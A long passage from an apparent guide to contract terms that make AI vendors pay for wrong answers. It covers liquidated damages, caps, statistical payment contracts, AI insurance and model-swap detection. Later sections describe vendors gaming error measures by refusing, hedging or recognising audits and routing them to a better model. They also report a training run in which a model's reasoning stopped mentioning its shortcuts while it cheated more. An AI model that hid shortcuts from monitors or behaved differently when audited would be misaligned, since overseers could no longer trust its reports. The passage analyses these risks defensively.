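Lawyers can make a good argument that courts should accept an agreed sum for AI errors, because the losses are often hard to prove. Courts can take that difficulty into account under both Lord Dunedin's last guideline and section 356. SCL's *Service Credits and Penalties* (2003) quotes an English judge, Lord Justice Diplock, who said in 1966 that the harder a loss is to prove, the more both sides gain from fixing a sum. His reasoning applies to the insurer, which would often have to spend more than $40 to trace the loss from one wrong answer.

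But a loss that is hard to prove in one case may be easy to estimate on average. The insurer cannot predict whether a particular policyholder will suffer from a wrong answer about flood cover, but it can count complaints and what it pays to settle them. A court is likely to accept an inaccurate estimate of the average, but much less likely to accept a number chosen without looking at those records. If the true average could plausibly be from $29 to $62, the difficulty of proof supports a choice of $40 or even $60 per error, but not the $1,111 per error that a flat $500,000 would represent at 2.9%.

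The argument also weakens if a breach causes no loss. The commentary on section 356 describes this as an extreme case, where a substantial agreed sum is unenforceable. A vendor might find a month when all the excess errors concerned a product that nobody bought. The insurer's definition of a material error reduces this risk by excluding harmless mistakes.

After two years, the insurer and other insurers will know much more about what wrong answers cost them, which will make the losses easier to prove. An estimate that was reasonable in the first contract may look careless if the parties copy it into the next one.

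### What remains if the clause fails

If an English court finds that an agreed sum is a penalty, the customer can still claim ordinary damages. The court will not reduce the sum to an enforceable amount, because English courts refuse to rewrite the clause. The court in Lake River likewise left the company to recover whatever loss it could prove.

For the insurer, this could be close to nothing. Suppose reviewers find 40 errors in the sample, a rate of 4%. The insurer estimates that about 12 of those answers led to a phone call and 4 to a complaint, at a total cost of $780. It would have to find the other 1,960 or so wrong answers from that month before it could claim for them.

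The vendor could also argue that 1,000 of the 2,000 errors were within its promise of an error rate of at most 2%. There is no obvious way to tell which errors those were, so a court might award half of the proven loss. The formula avoids this question because the vendor pays the average cost of an error for each error above the limit.

When loss is hard to prove, an agreed sum is easier to defend, but losing it also costs the customer more. A customer that demands an extravagant sum could end up with a claim worth a few hundred dollars instead of a reliable $40,000.

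A sole-remedy term can make this worse. It limits the insurer to the agreed sum, so if a court strikes out that sum, the vendor may argue that the insurer can claim nothing. The contract should allow ordinary damages, up to a stated limit, if a court refuses to enforce the payment. Unlike the free choice of remedies that causes trouble in New York, this would not let the insurer choose damages just to claim more. The right to terminate should be in a separate clause, as it was in Indiana's contract with IBM, so that it still applies if a court strikes out the payment.

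A sum that is too low normally still binds the customer. SCL describes an English case from the 1930s in which a contract set a payment of £20 for each week that a supplier was late in delivering a chemical plant. The supplier was 30 weeks late and the customer lost £5,850, but it recovered only £600. Similarly, if each wrong answer cost the insurer $400, it would receive $40,000 for a month with a 4% error rate, although the excess errors had cost it $400,000. A French judge might raise a derisory sum, but under English law the insurer should assume that it will be held to the sum it agreed.

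## Making the payment large enough to matter and certain to be paid

A payment that a court will enforce may still be too small to change what the vendor does. Good service costs money, because stronger models cost more to run and engineers' time is expensive. The vendor has a financial reason to keep its promise only if worse service would add more to its expected payments than it would save:

expected payment with worse service − expected payment with promised service > saving

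### What a cheaper model would cost the vendor

Suppose the insurer's vendor could switch to a cheaper model that saves it $30,000 a month but raises the error rate from 2% to 4%. The vendor owes $40 for each excess error if reviewers find at least 29 errors in a sample of 1,000. At a 2% error rate, it pays nothing in most months and about $21,000 in an unlucky one, averaging roughly $700 a month. At 4%, it pays an average of $39,600. Switching would save the vendor $30,000 a month but add about $39,000 in penalties, so it is better off keeping the current model.

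A monthly cap can reverse this result.

| Monthly cap | Average payment at 2% | Average payment at 4% | Result of switching to the cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $700 | $39,600 | vendor loses about $9,000 a month |
| 50% of the fee | $700 | $38,100 | vendor loses about $7,000 |
| 25% of the fee | $700 | $24,000 | vendor gains about $7,000 |
| 10% of the fee | $330 | $9,700 | vendor gains about $21,000 |

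The cap has to be at least a third of the monthly fee before the switch stops being profitable.

The insurer also has to collect the money. Even with no cap, the vendor loses by switching only if it expects to pay more than 77% of what it owes. If the insurer missed the claim deadline for one breach in four, the switch would be slightly profitable.

These figures leave out the vendor's reputation and its hope of renewal, which also discourage bad service. They assume the vendor knows how many errors the cheaper model would make. A vendor that hasn't tested that model may switch to it by mistake, however large the penalty.

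### How a credit becomes a price for breach

With a 10% cap and a sole-remedy term, the vendor can double its error rate and pay only $10,000 a month. The extra errors cost the insurer an estimated $40,000 a month, so the insurer bears three quarters of the loss.

An annual cap can have the same effect. Suppose the contract limits the vendor's payments to $300,000 a year, which is a quarter of the fees, the same share as GSA's cap on removal costs. Using the cheaper model all year saves the vendor $360,000, so it gains at least $60,000. If it owes $40,000 a month, it reaches the cap after seven and a half months and pays nothing for further errors that year.

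Claim deadlines reduce the price further because some customers will miss them. The insurer can avoid this by writing the contract so that the payment comes off the next invoice automatically once the parties have the sample's result.

The wording of the sole-remedy term determines what the vendor risks beyond service credits. Mallesons describes a range of negotiated positions. If credits are the "sole and exclusive remedy", the customer cannot terminate the contract because of missed targets. If they are only the sole financial remedy, the customer keeps the right to terminate. Some contracts also let the customer claim damages if its loss passes an agreed threshold, if the failure lasts for a set period, or if it terminates because of the failure.

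Another version gives the customer a limited time to choose between the credit and damages. Customers tend to resist this because they may not yet know what the failure cost them. The insurer would face the same difficulty with wrong answers about flood cover.

### Termination, step-in rights, earn-back and bonuses

The right to terminate can deter a vendor when a capped credit does not. Suppose the cap is 10%, the vendor makes a profit of $20,000 a month with the better model, and the insurer can end the one-year contract after three breaches in a row. If the vendor switches to a worse model at the start, it gains about $62,000 in three months and then loses nine months' profit, or $180,000. If it switches in the last three months, it has only the renewal to lose. The vendor must also believe that the insurer would terminate. Replacing an assistant is slow and expensive, so the vendor may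 expect the insurer to put up with a bad one.

Step-in rights let a customer take over a failing service, or give it to another supplier, until the first supplier fixes it. The insurer cannot repair a model it does not control, but it could send all claims questions to its call centre and charge the vendor for the extra staff, while the assistant kept answering simpler questions. To use another assistant instead, it would need its own copies of the instructions and document library.

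An earn-back clause refunds a credit if the vendor then performs well. This gives the vendor a reason to recover from a bad month, but it can also make deliberate breaches cheap. Suppose the vendor gets its money back if it avoids a breach for the next three months. It could use the cheaper model one month in four, with about a 90% chance of a refund each time. The credit would cost it about $3,800 on average, while the cheaper model would save it $30,000. A safer clause would refund only a small part of the credit, and only after the vendor had shown what went wrong and fixed it.

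A bonus can provide the same incentive as a penalty. The insurer could lower the monthly fee to $70,000 and pay a $32,000 bonus for each month with at most 28 errors in the sample. The vendor would then receive an average of about $101,000 a month at a 2% error rate and $71,000 at 4%, a difference just large enough to make the switch unprofitable. The insurer holds the money until the vendor has earned it, and an English court is more likely to treat a bonus as part of the price than as a penalty. But a single disputed error could decide whether the vendor receives the $32,000.

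### Payment by statistical test

The size of that bonus comes from a formula in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024). The paper is about moral hazard, which arises when one party can act against another's interests without being seen. A vendor paid by the token can secretly send requests to a cheaper model, and the customer may attribute a bad answer to chance.

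In their model, the customer scores the answers and pays according to the score. The contract with the lowest maximum payment turns out to be a statistical test multiplied by a sum of money. When there is one cheaper alternative, that sum is:

saving ÷ (chance that the better model passes − chance that the cheaper model passes)

At the insurer's threshold, an assistant with a 2% error rate passes in 96.7% of months, and one with a 4% error rate passes in 2.7%. The difference is 94 percentage points, so the payment is $30,000 ÷ 0.94, or about $32,000.

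Poor measurement makes the contract more expensive. If the insurer sampled only 200 answers and set the breach at 8 errors, the two pass rates would be 95% and 45%, and it would have to offer about $60,000. This would save 67 hours of reading a month but nearly double the money at stake.

The customer rarely knows how much the vendor would save by using a cheaper model, but Saig and colleagues show that the customer can use an upper estimate instead. In their tests with Llama models from 2023, this raised the average payment by about 15%. They also found that an easier set of programming problems required higher payments than a harder set. The models' pass rates were closer together on the easier problems, so it was harder to tell from the results which model had been used.

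When a judge scored conversations from 1 to 10, one of the best simple payment schemes paid nothing for the worst score, a base rate for most answers, and extra for the best. This would suit a vendor better than a single pass mark, because most acceptable answers would earn something.

Better measurement also costs money. In the simplest example in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), a good answer is worth $2 to the customer and costs the vendor $1 to produce, but inspecting it costs another $1, so the customer gains nothing from the deal. The paper proposes starting with a cheap check, such as the answer's length or the presence of certain keywords, and paying for a careful review only when the first result justifies it.

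In theory, a customer could avoid this cost by inspecting very rarely and making the payment enormous. The researchers regard this as unrealistic and examine contracts that limit such payments. Contract law also limits them. If the insurer checked one month in ten and charged ten times as much, the vendor's average payment would stay the same, but the vendor would owe about $400,000 after a bad month, which a court would probably call a penalty.

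### When the customer can leave at any time

These contracts assume that both sides know how long the service will last, but in practice customers cancel subscriptions and switch suppliers. Velasevic and colleagues show that two common-sense ways of paying for quality can fail when customers are free to leave.

The table compares two older models using results from a public leaderboard of AI agents on 50 programming tasks. It adds the average cost of working until a first success or a first failure.

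| | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 61% | 50% |
| Cost to the vendor per task | $27.03 | $8.05 |
| Average cost until the first success | $44.31 | $16.10 |
| Average cost until the first failure | $69.31 | $16.10 |

Suppose the customer pays the vendor for each success and leaves after the first one. The vendor gets one payment with either model, so it prefers Sonnet, which costs $28 less. Raising the payment doesn't change this preference, because the vendor would receive the higher sum with either model.

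When the number of tasks is fixed, the cheapest way for the customer to get the vendor to use the better model is to pay a large sum only if every task succeeds. But if the customer leaves after the first failure, the contract always ends with a failure, so the vendor never receives that sum and has no reason to use anything but the cheaper model.

#### The payment rule and its size

The rule that works for every way of leaving uses the same kind of running comparison as the insurer's test. When the customer leaves, it asks which model better explains the results so far. The vendor receives a fixed sum, *B*, if the results are at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheaper one. Otherwise it receives nothing. The smallest sum that works is:

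*B* = the largest value, over all ways of leaving, of (extra cost of the better model) ÷ (distance between the two models' results)

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two models' chances of producing any set of results. It is 0 if nobody could tell the models apart from their results and 1 if the results always identify the model.

On a contract for one task, Opus has a pass rate of 0.61 and Sonnet 0.50, a difference of 0.11, and Opus costs $18.98 more. To make the vendor choose Opus, the customer must therefore offer $173 for a success, and pays $105 on average. The reward must be this large because a single pass or failure is weak evidence of which model the vendor used.

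The insurer's monthly sample is far more informative. Its threshold of 29 errors is also the point at which a 4% error rate starts to explain the sample better than a 2% rate. For a one-month contract, the formula gives the same $32,000 as before.

Under this strict rule, an honest vendor that used Opus as promised would go unpaid 39% of the time in the one-task example. The customer can loosen the rule so that an honest vendor has, say, at most a 5% chance of going unpaid whenever the customer leaves, but must then offer a larger sum. In the calculations for Opus and Sonnet, the sum also rose relative to the sum for a fixed-length contract as the maximum length grew from 25 to 200 tasks.

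#### How far the results carry over

A customer cannot list every cheaper model that a vendor might use, so it matters whether a contract designed to deter one also deters others. Velasevic and colleagues designed a contract to make a vendor choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 over Claude Sonnet 3.7 and found that it also deterred every other Claude model on the leaderboard. But in an invented example, a contract could deter one model without deterring another that was both less accurate and more expensive.

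The payments also depend on good estimates of cost and accuracy. Fifty tasks give only a rough idea of a model's pass rate. If the real gap between Opus and Sonnet were 5 percentage points instead of 11, the one-task payment would have to be $380.

A bigger practical obstacle is that the customer must have enough bargaining power to set such terms, or be able to join with others that do. The insurer may have that power over a small vendor that wants a $1.2 million contract, but it has much less over a large model developer with standard terms and millions of customers. Such a developer would offer these terms only as a way to win business.

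### Money that the vendor cannot withhold

A vendor that cannot pay has less reason to worry about what it owes. Suppose the insurer's vendor has 30 customers with identical contracts. If their results are independent and all have a 2% error rate, the vendor owes about $21,000 a month in total. If one faulty model update raises every customer's error rate to 4%, the vendor owes about $1.2 million for a single month.

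The simplest protection is for the insurer to deduct the payment from the vendor's next bill, which covers payments of up to $100,000 a month. This does not help if the insurer has paid in advance or if the payment falls due after the last bill.

The parties could also use escrow, in which a neutral third party holds money until it is owed to one of them under the contract. A deposit of $120,000 would cover three months of penalties at a 4% error rate. If the vendor could otherwise earn 10% a year on that money, the deposit would cost it $12,000 a year, or 1% of its fees. With a performance bond, a bank or specialist company promises to pay the customer if the vendor fails to. It normally recovers the money from the vendor, so the vendor still bears the cost of its errors unless it goes bankrupt.

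*TokenBank* (Nexilume Research, 2026) proposes a market for financial contracts about AI services, including protection against service failures. A buyer pays a premium, the contract specifies which failures qualify and how much it covers, and a dedicated reserve funds the payments. The researchers evaluated the proposal partly by replaying 899,441 requests to AI services, but they had to assume commercial prices and how failures occur.

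The proposal has some weaknesses for a customer like the insurer. It compensates buyers in billing credits, which are worth little to a customer that wants to leave. The researchers acknowledge that its reserve can run out when many services fail together. A reserve of $500,000 would cover nearly two years of ordinary payments for the 30 customers above, but less than half of those for the month of the faulty update. A protection contract for wrong answers would also require the parties to agree on how to grade answers.

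### Insurance for missed AI targets

A vendor can also buy insurance against its AI underperforming. The reinsurer Munich Re has sold such cover since 2018, under a product now called aiSure. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re backs a vendor's performance guarantee and compensates customers for their losses if the AI falls short. It reviews how the vendor built and monitors the model, then uses past results to estimate the chance of underperformance. Premiums are lower for better and more stable models.

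Munich Re's *aiSure* describes the cover as suited to frequent, small losses that add up. The insurer's wrong answers fit that description well.

The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* reports on a version sold with Mosaic, a Bermudian insurer. The policy itself states the performance threshold, such as valuing a property within 10% of its sale price or detecting 98% of fraudulent transactions. A later sale or a confirmed fraud eventually shows whether the model was right. No comparable event shows whether a model answered a policyholder's question correctly, so an underwriter would have to rely on the contract's graded samples or pay for its own.

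Armilla AI sells policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Armilla AI (2026) announced a limit of up to $25 million per organisation for its liability policy, which covers other people's losses from AI errors. Armilla AI's *AI Insurance* (2026) describes a separate policy that pays the remedy owed to the customer when an AI agent misses a target in the contract. Armilla argues that vendors need this policy because many ordinary technology liability policies exclude guarantees about AI performance. Armilla has an interest in saying so, but a vendor should still check its existing policy for this exclusion before relying on it.

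The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) links insurance to its own safety standard. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories before it was insured against errors such as giving customers incorrect information.

| | Munich Re and Mosaic | Armilla AI | AIUC's cover for ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers payment | model misses the guaranteed level | claim for loss from an AI error, or a missed contract target under the separate policy | not set out in the announcement |
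| Highest published limit | €15 million | $25 million for the liability policy | none published in the announcement |
| Checks | past predictions compared with outcomes | independent certification with each liability policy | more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures |
| Published exclusions | outages, data breaches and negligent deployment are left to other policies | none in the announcements | none in the announcement |

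Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* lists the exclusions for the Munich Re and Mosaic cover. Under these exclusions, if a vendor released an update without testing it and the error rate doubled, the underwriter might call that negligent deployment and refuse to pay. The insurer should read the policy before accepting it as security, and ask to be paid directly.

There is little public evidence of how readily insurers pay claims under these policies. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the product concept had claims experience behind it, but the article gives no numbers. Claims under other policies are also hard to count. Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, reports that confirmed AI claims understate the real exposure because losses are hidden in cyber, directors' and general liability policies.

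Vendors can rely less and less on those older policies. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) describes a RAND study which found that most insurers' policies neither clearly cover nor exclude AI losses. According to Jones Day (2026), a company that writes standard insurance terms for the US market has introduced an optional exclusion for losses arising from generative AI.

### Whether insurance weakens the incentive

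If an underwriter pays the whole $39,600, the vendor can switch to the cheaper model and keep the full $30,000 saving, at least until its premium rises. Insurance would then guarantee that the customer is paid, but it would also remove the vendor's reason to avoid triggering the payment.

A deductible, the part of each loss that the vendor pays itself, restores some of the incentive. With a deductible of $35,000 a month, switching to a 4% error rate would still cost the vendor about $1,000 more than it saved. If a bad update raised the error rate to 20%, the vendor would owe $360,000 under the uncapped formula, but it would pay only $35,000 and the underwriter would pay the rest.

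But a deductible limits what the vendor itself pays, just as a cap does. If an even worse model saved $60,000 a month, the vendor would gain at least $25,000 by using it, and the underwriter would pay for the extra errors. The policy therefore also needs to exclude deliberate downgrades, and the underwriter needs a way to find out which model answered the questions.

Underwriters can improve behaviour if they solve that problem. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates a financial incentive to reduce risk and that insurers can often require particular precautions. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), a startup called Harbor plans to go further by monitoring every AI agent a client runs, blocking bad actions before they happen and insuring the remaining risk.

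AIUC has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It could gain customers by making certification easy. AIUC replies that it would then lose money on claims. That is a good answer if AIUC bears a large share of those losses rather than leaving most of them to other insurers.

### Higher prices and smaller vendors

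Vendors object that guarantees raise prices. The insurer's uncapped formula costs a vendor with a true error rate of 2% about $700 a month on average, or 0.7% of the fee. At a true rate of 3%, it costs about $16,000 a month. If a vendor charges much more than $700 a month for the guarantee, it may expect to miss the target or may not know its own error rate, and either would be useful for the insurer to learn before signing.

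The average understates the problem for a small firm, which could go bankrupt after one $360,000 month that a large competitor would survive. If every customer demanded uncapped payments, small vendors might leave the market, and buyers would have fewer choices. Insurance sellers reply that their cover lets such firms offer a guarantee they could not otherwise afford. Munich Re adds that a guarantee can speed up a sale by reducing the need for a long trial.

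That reply works better for established products than for new ones. Mosaic's cover requires data comparing a model's past predictions with what happened, and a new vendor has no such history. Data Science Conversations, a podcast that discussed Munich Re's cover, lists scarce data and the risk that many clients depend on similar underlying models among the difficulties of setting premiums. Small vendors that build on the same developer's model could all need to claim in the same month.

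The insurer could instead accept a lower cap for a new vendor's first three months, while the monthly samples build a record that an underwriter can use. The contract should set the date when the full cap of at least a third of the fee takes effect. During those months, the insurer could rely on a right to terminate at short notice, which does the vendor little harm if the assistant performs as promised.

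## Preventing gaming and keeping the measure valid when the model changes

A large and certain payment gives the vendor a strong reason to lower its measured error rate, and there may be easier ways to do that than giving policyholders better answers. Gaming means meeting a measure without delivering what it was meant to represent. IT suppliers did this by closing tickets early, and an AI vendor can do it by changing one instruction. A change to the model or the equipment that runs it can also make the measure stop working, even if nobody intends it.

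### Refusing, hedging and passing questions on

A vendor can lower the error rate by making the assistant decline hard questions. Suppose the insurer's assistant makes 1,500 errors on 50,000 questions a month, a rate of 3%. The vendor sets it to decline 4,000 of the hardest questions, which used to produce 700 of those errors. The remaining 800 errors are 1.6% of 50,000, so the vendor now meets its 2% target. Excluding refusals from the count would not prevent this, because 800 errors out of 46,000 is still only 1.7%. If all 4,000 policyholders ring the call centre at $15 a call, the insurer spends $60,000 to avoid errors that would have cost it an estimated $28,000.

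Hedging is harder to spot. A reviewer looking for material errors would probably pass the answer "Your policy may cover flood damage, so please check your documents", because it contains nothing false about any policy.

The usual sign of either tactic is that errors fall while refusals or vague answers increase, often soon after a change to the instructions. The remedy is a paired measure, a second target on which the vendor does worse if it games the first. The insurer already has a target for wrongful refusals. Its reviewers could also record whether each policyholder got a usable answer, and the vendor could promise usable answers to at least 90% of the questions that the policy documents settle. Questions that the documents leave open are excluded because refusing to answer them is correct.

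Transferring hard questions to the insurer's staff has the same effect on the error rate, and shows up as a rise in transfers on difficult topics such as claims. The insurer cannot simply limit all transfers, because the contract requires some, such as when a policyholder asks for a person. Instead, reviewers can read a sample of transferred conversations and count those the assistant should have handled, and the vendor can pay the cost of a call for each. A price per resolved conversation, like Intercom's, gives the vendor the opposite incentive, to keep people away from staff.

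### Tests that the vendor can recognise

If the insurer tests the assistant every month with the same 500 questions, the vendor can train it on them. The assistant might then get 99% of the test right while giving wrong answers to 4% of policyholders. The insurer can detect this by also testing the assistant on new questions and comparing the two scores.

The vendor may have done nothing dishonest, since it is supposed to fix the errors that reviewers report. But once it has fixed them, the reviewed questions are no longer a fair sample of the rest. The insurer should keep those questions to check that the repairs last, and calculate the monthly rate from new conversations.

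A vendor could also use a better model whenever it recognises an audit. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider could compare incoming requests with known test questions, then send matches to the promised model and everything else to a cheaper one. The insurer prevents this by drawing a random sample of real conversations after the month ends.

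Random sampling still leaves the vendor some reason to cheat. With no cap, the vendor loses money if it moves all its traffic to the cheaper model, which saves $30,000 a month and makes errors in 4% of answers, but it can profit by moving only a fifth. That would save $6,000 a month and raise the overall error rate from 2% to 2.4%. The sample would reach the 29-error threshold in about 17% of months, and the vendor's average payment would rise from $700 to about $4,000, leaving it about $2,700 a month better off. The margin that protects an honest vendor from an unlucky sample also makes a small amount of cheating profitable, so the insurer needs some way to detect the swap itself.

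### Detecting a swapped model

Different models tend to word their answers differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use this to check whether a service is running the model it advertises. The tester sends 20 to 25 prompts, about ten times each, both to the service and to a reference copy of the model. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which the two have the same token. It then calculates:

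gap = average matches within the service's answers + average matches within the reference answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

If both sets of answers come from the same model, the gap should be close to zero. In a hypothetical example, two answers from the service match at 20 positions on average, two reference answers match at 22, and a service answer and a reference answer match at 15. The gap is 20 + 22 − (2 × 15), or 12. To see whether chance could explain this gap, the program can shuffle all the answers into two random groups many times and recalculate the gap each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a gap of at least 12, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

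In simulations, the test detected changes such as watermarking or compression (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It always detected a swap to an entirely different model, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per test. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the models Meta had published.

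A difference in software or settings also changes the wording, so this result does not prove that the 11 services were cheating. A different model might even be more accurate. On coding tasks, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between how much the wording differed and how much the accuracy differed. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the vendor for its records and an explanation, and the error payment should still depend on wrong answers.

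Mixing two models makes detection much harder. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with answers from a compressed version, the same test did no better than chance. They also examined other methods:

- Asking the model what it is. An instruction can make it name a different model, and models rarely know their own size or version.
- Training a program to recognise each model's style. It could not tell original models from compressed ones, with accuracy close to 50%.
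- Comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each token. This is more sensitive, but it requires a reference copy, and many services do not reveal enough of the probabilities.
- Running the model in secure hardware that certifies which software and model it is using. This gives the strongest evidence. It reduced total output by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, but the provider has to agree to install it.

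*API-TAIL* (2026), a newer method from TokenRhythm Technologies, handles mixing better. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the program first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers that remain very surprising, which are more likely to come from a substitute.

When a provider swapped 10% of its answers, the method detected the swap with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. But in one setting it never detected a swap to an older model from the same family.

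*API-TAIL* also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT. For closed models, the insurer can store answers from the day the contract starts and compare later answers with them using Gao and colleagues' test. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify that a service is running the right model, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

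The developer's billing records may be better evidence. If the vendor promised to use one version of a closed model for every answer, these records should show enough traffic on that version for 50,000 answers a month. The insurer can require the vendor to let the developer send the records directly to the insurer.

### When the sign of a fault disappears

Training can also remove the visible sign of a fault without removing the fault. In October 2026, Google reported a case of this from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In this run, Google's penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

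| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a big improvement while the model was probably cheating more. The penalty probably caused the fall in mentions of shortcuts, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

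The finding is about training, which changes a model directly, whereas a contractual payment affects a company, whose staff can decide to fix a fault, hide it or ignore it. Google also described only one small run. The run shows that a fault can become hidden without anyone intending it, but not that vendors who face penalties will conceal errors.

A badly chosen measure could cause a similar problem. If the insurer charged the vendor each time the assistant told a policyholder "I made a mistake earlier", the vendor might train the assistant to admit fewer mistakes. Policyholders could then get the same wrong answers without the corrections. Payments should depend on errors that reviewers find by comparing answers with the policy terms, and never on the assistant's admissions.

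Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) that contracts and training goals are incomplete in the same way. Nobody can list every situation in advance, so rewarding only what is on the list can produce bad behaviour elsewhere. In one of their examples, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path because its goal does not mention vases. A human worker would walk around the vase, even though the employment contract does not mention it either, because law and custom fill the gap. The insurer has to deal with gaps both in its own contract and in the goal the developer used to train the model.

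### Faults that nobody intended

In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. The table summarises Anthropic's account in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour | from 4 September |
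| Some servers had the wrong configuration | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| A change exposed a fault in the software that selects tokens | 25 August | the most likely token sometimes disappeared from consideration | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, and 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found it hard to distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not investigate until late that month. Its own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The faults also had different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports did not point to one cause. Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

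A promise to use a fixed version of a model would not have prevented any of this, since the faults affected named versions.

The insurer's monthly sample might have missed the first fault too. If 0.8% of requests had gone wrong, each with a material error, the error rate would have risen from 1.5% to about 2.3%. A sample of 1,000 would then reach the breach threshold in about one month in eight. Cheaper, more frequent checks work better for sudden faults. A program can ask the assistant the same hundred questions every day and look for changed answers, or search every conversation for characters from an unexpected alphabet. After the incidents, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

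It also recorded the decline on its public status page, as it would an outage, under the title *Model output quality* (2025). The insurer's vendor should have to pass on such notices within a day, so the insurer can check more conversations from the affected dates.

Disputes about quality continued in 2026. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects complaints that a late-August update to Google's Gemini app made it refuse harmless requests, including a question about converting a document's format. The release notes listed only "the latest advances from our models". The site exists to document AI's downsides, and users' complaints cannot show how common the refusals were. In December, some users claimed that Google had weakened its Gemini 4 Neon model, and a Google DeepMind engineer denied it, according to the Japanese technology site すまほん!!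 (2026). A customer could test such a claim using answers saved before the alleged change.

### Contract terms that protect the measure

The insurer can add the following invented terms to the nine in its clause.

10. Paired targets. The Vendor must meet the targets for Material Errors, wrongful refusals and avoidable transfers in the same month. A good result on one does not make up for a bad result on another.
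11. Records. The Vendor sends the Insurer a copy of every conversation within an hour of its end, with the model version, the version of the instructions and a list of the documents retrieved. If the Vendor cannot supply a conversation within five working days, each Answer in it counts as an error.
12. Sample. After each month ends, the Insurer draws the sample at random from its own copies. The Vendor does not learn which Answers are in it until reviewers have graded them.
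13. Fixed version. The Vendor uses the model version in Schedule A for every Answer and gives at least 60 days' notice of a change. It may make an urgent security change immediately if it tells the Insurer the same day.
14. Test period. Before a planned change, the old and new versions answer the same 1,000 recent questions. The Insurer may reject a new version that makes more errors. Both versions stay available for 30 days after it accepts one.
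15. New baseline. After a change, the parties measure the automatic judge's accuracy again, save a new set of answers for later comparison and restart any running test. The 2% target stays the same.
16. False reports. If a report understated what the Vendor owed, the Vendor pays the difference, interest and the cost of the investigation. If it falsified the report deliberately, the Insurer may also end the contract, and the cap does not apply.

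Term 11 gives the insurer its own copies of the records, so it can see any later change. This prevents the problem that arose in Cornwall, where Serco's employees altered the only original records. Holding copies also makes the insurer responsible for policyholders' private conversations, so it should limit who can read them and delete them once the period for disputes has passed.

The last sentence of term 15 stops a vendor from using a model change to weaken its promise. A vendor might argue that a new model with an error rate of 2.5% needs a target of 3%. The insurer should accept a higher target only in return for a concession, such as a lower fee.

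Repayment alone is a weak deterrent to false reports. If a vendor hides a $40,000 payment and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, it will repay only $10,000 on average. A much larger repayment might be an unenforceable penalty, so the insurer is safer relying on its own records, which make a false report much easier to detect.

### When a developer retires the model

A vendor cannot keep using a fixed version of a closed model after the developer withdraws it. Suppose the insurer's vendor needs two weeks to choose and configure a replacement, a week to test it and a week to fix any problems found. Adding a 30-day overlap, the length GSA requires for a major version, brings the total to 58 days. The table compares this with the minimum notice three companies promised in their published policies as of 2025.

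| Supplier | Minimum notice | Time left after a 58-day change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | six months | about four months |
| Anthropic, for publicly released models | 60 days | 2 days |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, for full releases | 60 days | 2 days |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, for previews | 30 days | 28 days too few |

Developers can change these policies, so the vendor should have the notice period written into its contract with the supplier. If it gets 60 days' notice, it must also tell the insurer almost immediately. It should not build the assistant on a preview model. An open-weight model avoids the problem because the vendor can keep its own copy indefinitely, but the vendor must then run and maintain the model itself.

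Asking both versions the same questions gives stronger evidence than comparing one month's sample with the next. The table shows an invented result for 1,000 questions.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 962 | 20 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 10 |

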